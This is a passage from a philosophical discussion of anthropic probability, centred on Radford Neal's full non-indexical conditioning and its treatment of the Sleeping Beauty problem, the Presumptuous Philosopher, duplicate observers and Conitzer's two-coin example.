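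Bostrom argued for SSA by considering a universe so vast that someone somewhere makes every possible observation, however misleading. Some of these freak observers might even be brains that condense by chance out of clouds of gas. The mere fact that someone has observed something is then no evidence that it is true. Neal points out that ordinary mistakes are enough to raise the problem, since at least one scientific observation in a billion is probably wrong and the observable universe may well have more than a billion inhabited planets.

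FNC handles ordinary observational errors by using the rest of your memories. Suppose an instrument almost always gives the reading you remember if a hypothesis is true, but gives it only one time in a billion if the hypothesis is false. Someone with all your memories, including this reading, is then about a billion times more likely to exist if the hypothesis is true. Mistaken observers on other planets don't affect this, because they don't share your other memories. The method fails only if the universe is so large that it probably contains someone with your other memories who got this reading in error.

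Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be for a duplicate of you to be likely. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and if each stores a single bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Genetic differences multiply this by only about 10^180,000. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with 10^10 inhabitants for 10^10 generations, there would be 10^42 observers in total, so the universe would have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe. The estimate is rough, but its exact size hardly matters, because the exponent would still be about 30 million if only one neuron in a thousand stored an independent bit.

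An infinite universe exceeds any such figure, and Neal acknowledges that most current cosmological theories favour one. Someone with your memories would then exist with probability 1 whatever else was true, so under FNC none of your observations would be evidence for anything. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now, as people do in everyday life, because whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast is unlikely to affect questions about our own surroundings. That may be true, and it is a reason to expect a better rule to agree with FNC, but it does not repair FNC. Neal accepts that infinite universes need a more general version. Barlow's indexical rules still work when duplicates are common, and the halfer and thirder versions differ little in systems with many observers and many independent parts. But Barlow's proofs cover only finite sets of possible observers, and the extension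 Barlow mentions still requires a finite expected number of observers.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

FNC favours theories with more observers as strongly as SSA+SIA does when the universe is too small to contain duplicates, so the cosmological objection to SIA applies to FNC too. Bostrom's example is the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is almost certain, before any test, that the theory with more observers is the true one of two. Neal defends this conclusion when both theories give the universe the same size and differ only in how densely observers occur.

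In 1983 Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets can form only in a special region of the galaxy. Suppose this region makes up a tenth of the galaxy, and an equally plausible rival theory holds that such planets form everywhere. FNC gives odds of 10 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because under it there would be a tenth as many planets where someone with your memories could arise. If astronomers then find that the sun lies inside the special region, the odds return to even. Neal checks this reasoning by imagining companion observers who live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the sun's atmosphere would count our planet's existence as evidence against Marochnik's theory, but would return to even odds once they learnt where the sun was. SSA without SIA, if its reference class contains only beings who live on planets, starts at even odds and moves to 10 to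 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory after the sun's location is known.

Larger shifts are harder to accept. Suppose you calculate the number of earth-like planets in the galaxy using Newton's theory of gravity and get a thousand, then repeat the calculation using Einstein's and get a billion. Allowing for possible mistakes, you think the two figures are equally likely. FNC makes the billion figure a million times more likely than the thousand, even if you haven't checked either calculation.

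Neal's partial answer is that a crowded galaxy also makes your existence less likely, since another species might have colonised the earth before humans evolved. One factor in his simple model of this is the probability that single-celled life gives rise to multicellular life. Someone who initially puts this at 11.1% on average should raise it to 13.7% if species never interfere with one another, but keep it at 11.1% if the potential for interference is high. This makes extreme certainty about any single factor less likely, though only because we have not, as far as we know, met another species.

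No such limit applies when theories disagree about the size of the universe. If one predicts 10^24 galaxies and another 10^12, FNC makes the first a trillion times likelier, and Neal concedes that no story about companions supports this result. He replies that we have no sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to such theories. Supporters of the smaller universe could also add a trillion separate universes like it to cancel the advantage. These are reasons to distrust any figure in this area, including FNC's. Under SIA the preference for size has no limit, and Barlow notes that thirder methods, with some plausible extensions, lead to complete certainty that the universe is infinite without any observations. Under FNC the preference at least stops growing once a duplicate of you is nearly certain, but by then the odds can exceed 10^30,000,000,000 to 1. FNC therefore favours universes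 so large that it stops working in them, which makes it awkward for Neal to set them aside.

Neal holds that these difficulties do not affect Sleeping Beauty, because the experiment's only unusual requirement is a very good amnesia drug, and ordinary methods should be enough to solve it. A future theory that covers duplicates should not change the answer, just as relativity did not change the answers people had worked out from Newton's mechanics. This is plausible for a human Beauty in a universe of moderate size, where q is tiny. In an infinite universe, however, someone has Beauty's exact experience whether her own coin landed Heads or Tails, and conditioning on that fact would leave her credence at 1/2. Neal's 1/3 therefore depends on ignoring the possibility of an infinite universe, or on the more general rule that nobody has yet supplied.

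## Should random details change Beauty's credence?

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) gives 1/3 only because of details that have nothing to do with the coin toss, such as a fly on the wall. If Beauty's two awakenings were identical, it would give 1/2. Neal doesn't see this as a problem, because he holds that any detail that changes the answer is relevant. Critics argue that if such details matter under FNC, then FNC is calculating something other than the credence Beauty should have.

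### A change Beauty can predict

Under FNC, the AI Beauty's credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 2/5 when she receives her first random bit, whether it is 0 or 1. A reader asked Van Horn why she doesn't move to 2/5 before the bit arrives, since she already knows she will. Normally she should, because a present credence is the average of the credences one might have after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. If those later credences are all 2/5, so is the average. More generally, under the Reflection Principle, one should already hold a credence one is certain to hold later.

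Van Horn answers in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* that the averaging rule requires mutually exclusive observations. Under FNC, Beauty learns either "0 is the first bit on some day" or "1 is the first bit on some day", and after Tails both can be true. On Sunday, each has probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8, so they add up to more than 1. After one bit, Beauty's credence in Tails is 3/5, so the averaging rule would give Tails a probability of 5/8 × 3/5 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4 on Sunday, instead of the fair coin's 1/2. The extra 1/4 is the probability of Tails with different bits on the two days, a case the sum counts twice.

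This explains how FNC produces the change, but not why Beauty should accept it. As a commenter on the post objected, each awakening receives only one bit, and its value is unrelated to anything of interest. Once Beauty is awake and waiting, "the next bit will be 0" and "the next bit will be 1" do exclude each other. All thirders must accept one predictable change, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, but Beauty loses track of the day in between. She stays awake and forgets nothing while she waits for a bit.

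A human Beauty would hardly notice the problem, because she takes in so many details on waking that her credence in heads is practically 1/3 before she can start thinking about the coin.

### Copies that remember and forget

The researcher Stuart Armstrong shows in *Anthropics* that these predictable changes can be very large. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain one copy of you or 100. The copies start out identical and never communicate, and each sees its own sequence of random bits. After n bits, the probability that some copy has seen exactly your sequence is 2^−n in the small world and 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^100 in the large one. FNC compares these two numbers:

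| Bits remembered | Someone has your sequence, small world | Someone has your sequence, large world | Your credence in the small world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.958 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.093 | 0.0104 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.000095 | 0.0099 |

The last figure is practically 1/101, which the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions together (SSA+SIA) give from the start. You know before seeing the first bit that your credence will fall from 1/2 to about 1/101, whichever bits you see.

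If every copy forgets all but its last bit, your credence in the small world returns to about 1/3, as in the second row. You now think the small world is more than thirty times as likely as before, although you have only forgotten nineteen random bits that had nothing to do with the size of the world.

In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong finds a similar fault in the self-indication assumption (SIA). Someone tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands Tails, or a minute later if it lands Heads. During that minute there are two of you after Tails and one after Heads, so SIA gives Tails a probability of 2/3. Afterwards there are two of you either way, so the probability returns to 1/2. You can therefore predict how your credence about a past toss will change. FNC gives almost the same figures if the copies' experiences vary.

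One reader defended SIA with an example in which a coin kills you if it lands Heads and spares you if it lands Tails. If you survive, you should be certain of Tails, even though you knew beforehand that any survivor would be certain of it. So a predictable change in credence can be reasonable when the coin affects who is there to hold the belief. This is a fair defence of SIA, under which credences change when copies appear. It doesn't help FNC in the case of the random bits, because the number of copies stays the same as the bits arrive.

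Armstrong also found a fault in the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which implies that you could change the probability of a past coin toss by choosing whether to create more copies of yourself. He concluded that anthropic probability was incoherent and that problems about copies belong to decision theory. He later changed his mind, and the titles of his posts from 2019 and 2021 describe the rival probabilities as answers to different questions. FNC does answer a clear question: among all the cases in which at least one person has this exact experience, in what fraction did the coin land Heads? The researchers may be asking Beauty a different question.

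### Two sons and a hidden search

Some critics object that FNC treats Beauty's experience as if someone had chosen it in advance and then searched the awakenings for it. A puzzle about two sons shows why this would matter. A man has two sons, each equally likely to have been born on any day of the week. How likely is it that they were born on the same day of the week?

If you learn only that at least one of the two sons was born on a Tuesday, 13 of the 49 possible pairs of days remain. Both sons were born on a Tuesday in only one of those pairs, so the probability that both were is 1/13. If you instead pick a son at random, ask him which day he was born on, and he says "Tuesday", the probability is 1/7. Each of the other twelve pairs has only one Tuesday, so it had a half chance of producing that reply and counts half as much, which gives 1/(1 + 12 × 1/2) = 1/7. The probabilities differ because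 you learned in different ways that at least one son was born on a Tuesday.

Suppose Beauty sees three random bits, 111. Under FNC, she conditions on 111 occurring on at least one day. The probability of this is 1/8 after Heads and 15/64 after Tails, which gives Heads 8/23, or about 0.35. If she had resolved on Sunday to answer only on seeing 111, this would be the right figure for the runs of the experiment in which she answered at least once. If she had resolved to answer on either 000 or 001, the figure would be 4/11, and if she had resolved to answer on any sequence, it would be 1/2. But Beauty made no such resolution. A comment on *Anthropics* calls the core of FNC "essentially a cute trick" for this reason. Critics argue that she has learnt that 111 occurred on an awakening nobody chose for its bits, which is equally likely after Heads and Tails, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

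Neal agrees that you have to model how the information arrived, and that the answer is 1/7 for a son you actually meet. He replies that Beauty always has more than three bits of evidence. In the comments on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, he mentions whether her nose itches and how loudly the fluorescent light is buzzing. He compares refusing to condition on such details to ignoring air resistance in a physics problem after someone has calculated that it matters.

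The example of the two sons shows how detail helps. Suppose the son you meet has another feature, which each son has independently with probability r. FNC conditions on at least one son having both this feature and a Tuesday birthday, so the probability that the brothers share a weekday is (2 − r)/(14 − r). This is 1/13 if everyone has the feature (r = 1) and almost 1/7 if the feature is very rare. A detailed enough description fits only the son you met, so it no longer matters whether you met him by chance or someone searched for him.

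But there are always two sons, whereas the number of Beauty's awakenings depends on the coin. The critics object that FNC assumes a selection procedure, but they also assume one when they get 1/2 by treating the present awakening as a random draw from those that occur. This is SSA without SIA, with only Beauty's own awakenings in the reference class.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that puzzles of this kind arise because no selection procedure is stated, and uses wolves to show how the procedure affects the answer. Suppose a forest holds a single pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten. If someone is certain to show you a wolf, seeing one leaves both sizes equally likely. If the forest instead holds one pack of five and one of ten, and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack.

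FNC also leaves the odds even between a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten when someone is bound to show you a wolf. You are the only viewer, and you are as likely to see a wolf with these particular features with either pack size. Beauty's case is harder because nobody shows her an awakening. Halfers treat her like the viewer, who was bound to see some wolf. Under FNC she is more like a wolf that notices its own torn ear, and a wolf with exactly that ear is about twice as likely to exist in the larger pack.

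### Nearly identical awakenings

Another objection in the comments on Van Horn's post concerns awakenings that differ only slightly. Suppose Beauty sees a dot at the exact centre of her field of vision on one day and very slightly to the right on the other. The researchers decide at random which day gets which dot, so she can't tell the day from the dot. If everything else is the same and the displacement is too small to notice, it should make no difference. But under FNC, identical awakenings count once and different ones count twice, so Beauty's credence in Heads must fall from 1/2 to 1/3 as the dots move apart. No particular distance seems the right place for a sudden drop. Defining "the same experience" as "within a certain distance" doesn't work either, because the first dot could then be the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, while the first and third were different.

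FNC can answer part of this, because it conditions on what Beauty perceives rather than on where the dot is. Suppose she notices the displacement half the time. After Heads, the dot looks central to her with probability 3/4. After Tails, it is certain to look central on at least one day. If it looks central now, her credence in Heads is (3/4)/(3/4 + 1) = 3/7. Her credence would be 1/2 if she never noticed the displacement and 1/3 if she always did, and it falls gradually between these values as the displacement becomes easier to see.

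The answer still requires a definite fact about whether two perceptions are the same. Human perceptions may be too vague for that, though this hardly matters for a human Beauty, whose days differ in countless other ways. There is such a fact for an AI with digital inputs, but FNC seems to make Beauty's credence depend on it too much. FNC gives 1/3 if the researchers make one pixel in a million differ between the two days, and 1/2 if they don't. SSA+SIA gives 1/3 in both cases.

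Neal has some reason to count identical experiences only once. He asks whether an AI that runs on three synchronised computers, all producing the same thoughts, is three AIs or one. Many people would say one, since the extra computers are just backups. But if one computer makes a tiny error, FNC requires him to count a second experience in full. The commenter who raised the dot made a similar point about value, and could not see why a second identical copy should add nothing when an almost identical one adds its full value.

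### What "today" adds

Ackermans, a thirder, criticises models without indexical information for a different reason. In a footnote on the 2016 model by Cisewski and colleagues, which resembles FNC, Ackermans calls such models "insufficiently strong" because they don't express the fact that Beauty is awake today. The footnote gives no argument for this, but the lucid-dream argument suggests a reason. Being awake today rules out the Tuesday after Heads, whether or not Beauty's two awakenings differ. The lucid-dream argument therefore gives 1/3 even when the awakenings are identical, whereas FNC gives 1/2.

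Van Horn objected that "today is Monday" changes its truth value during the experiment. Ackermans replies that "today" refers to the whole period from one midnight to the next, so the sentence expresses the same proposition throughout that day. Beauty can condition on it in the ordinary way as long as she knows that midnight has not passed. This seems right. An AI whose two mornings are identical cannot describe either one uniquely, but it may still be able to refer to one as "this morning", since people often refer to things they could not describe uniquely.

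Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* offers a reason to leave "today" out. According to time-slice rationality, what you should believe now does not depend directly on what you believe at other times, and your beliefs at other times count for no more than other people's. Builes combines this with the aim of being accurate. If Beauty's credence in Heads is h, her inaccuracy at each awakening is (1 − h)² after Heads and h² after Tails. If she minimises her expected total inaccuracy over all her awakenings, h² counts twice after Tails and the best h is 1/3. If she minimises her expected average inaccuracy per awakening, h² counts once and the best h is 1/2.

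To choose between these aims, Builes changes the story so that, after Tails, a perfect duplicate of Beauty wakes on Tuesday in her place. If Beauty cares about her own total inaccuracy, her answer changes from 1/3 to 1/2, because the second awakening is now someone else's. Only the facts about personal identity have changed, and according to time-slice rationality these should not matter. In another case, a surgeon replaces half of Beauty's body before Tuesday. If she is undecided whether the person who wakes would still be her, her credence in Heads would be 5/12, and she could revise it by reading journal articles on personal identity. Builes therefore prefers the average, and gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in Heads both before and after she learns that it is Monday.

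Thirders can instead add up the inaccuracy of everyone who has Beauty's evidence, whoever those people are. This gives 1/3 in both stories without relying on personal identity, although it brings back the preference for universes with more observers. Builes shows that someone could have a principled reason to leave "today" out, but not that Ackermans is wrong to include it.

Builes's argument is also odd support for FNC. Builes ends up with the Halfer Rule, which is the same as FNC in that Beauty should condition only on the strongest non-indexical fact that follows from her evidence. Builes gets 1/2 because the awakenings in the story are indistinguishable. If Beauty may also use the fly and the buzzing light, the Halfer Rule gives her a credence of just over 1/3.

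An example by Titelbaum, which Builes discusses, shows that random details can be an advantage. The researchers toss the usual coin on Monday night and add another toss on Tuesday that affects nothing. A double halfer who splits the 1/2 for Tails equally between the two days has to say that today's coin will land Heads with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, which is strange for a fair coin. If Beauty's experience is detailed enough, FNC can replace "today" with "the day on which Beauty has this experience". Each of the three possible awakenings then has probability close to 1/3, so the probability of Heads is about 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

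### Conitzer's two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) tests that rule on a case where the right answer seems obvious. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual amnesia in between, and show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. When she wakes and sees Heads, how likely should she think it is that the two coins landed the same way?

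Conitzer argues that when Beauty sees Heads, her credence that the two coins match should be 1/2, since the result of one fair toss is no evidence about whether another matches it. The Halfer Rule, applied to the coins alone, eliminates only the case of two Tails. The coins match in one of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the rule gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees Tails, so Beauty can predict before looking that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. She can also predict that it will return to 1/2 if the researchers then tell her which day it is. She stays awake and loses no memories between these last two credences, which makes this an especially bad violation of the Reflection Principle. The usual thirder method gives 1/2 throughout, because Beauty sees Heads at four possible awakenings and the coins match in two of them.

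A reader put this example to Neal as an objection to FNC. To see how FNC handles it, let p be the probability that the rest of Beauty's present experience occurs on any given day, independently of the coins and of the other day. If both coins landed Heads, the probability that she sees Heads together with this further detail at least once is 2p − p². If only one did, it is p, and this can happen in two ways. The four outcomes of the tosses were equally likely on Sunday, so

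P(coins match | Heads seen with this detail) = (2p − p²) / (2p − p² + 2p) = (2 − p)/(4 − p).

With no further detail, p = 1 and the answer is 1/3, which is the same mistake the Halfer Rule makes. If p is 1/1,000, the answer is 0.4999. A human Beauty therefore gets the right answer here, by the same rule that gives her about 1/3 in the original problem.

FNC also does well on a second version, in which the researchers save money by waking Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed Heads. The formula is the same, because it doesn't depend on what she would have experienced on a Tails day. A halfer who treats the present awakening as a random draw from those that occur gets 1/2 in the first version but 1/3 in the second. That halfer has to explain why letting Beauty sleep through Tails days should affect what she believes on a Heads day.

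The result is much worse for an AI that sees only the coin. Its credence that the coins match drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when it sees the coin, whether heads or tails. Random bits then raise its credence to 3/7 after one bit and 0.4999 after ten. The bits carry no information about either coin, so if 1/2 is correct after ten bits, it was also correct before any arrived. Conitzer argues that nobody could reasonably hold the Halfer Rule's credence of 1/3 here, and FNC gives the AI the same credence for the same reason.
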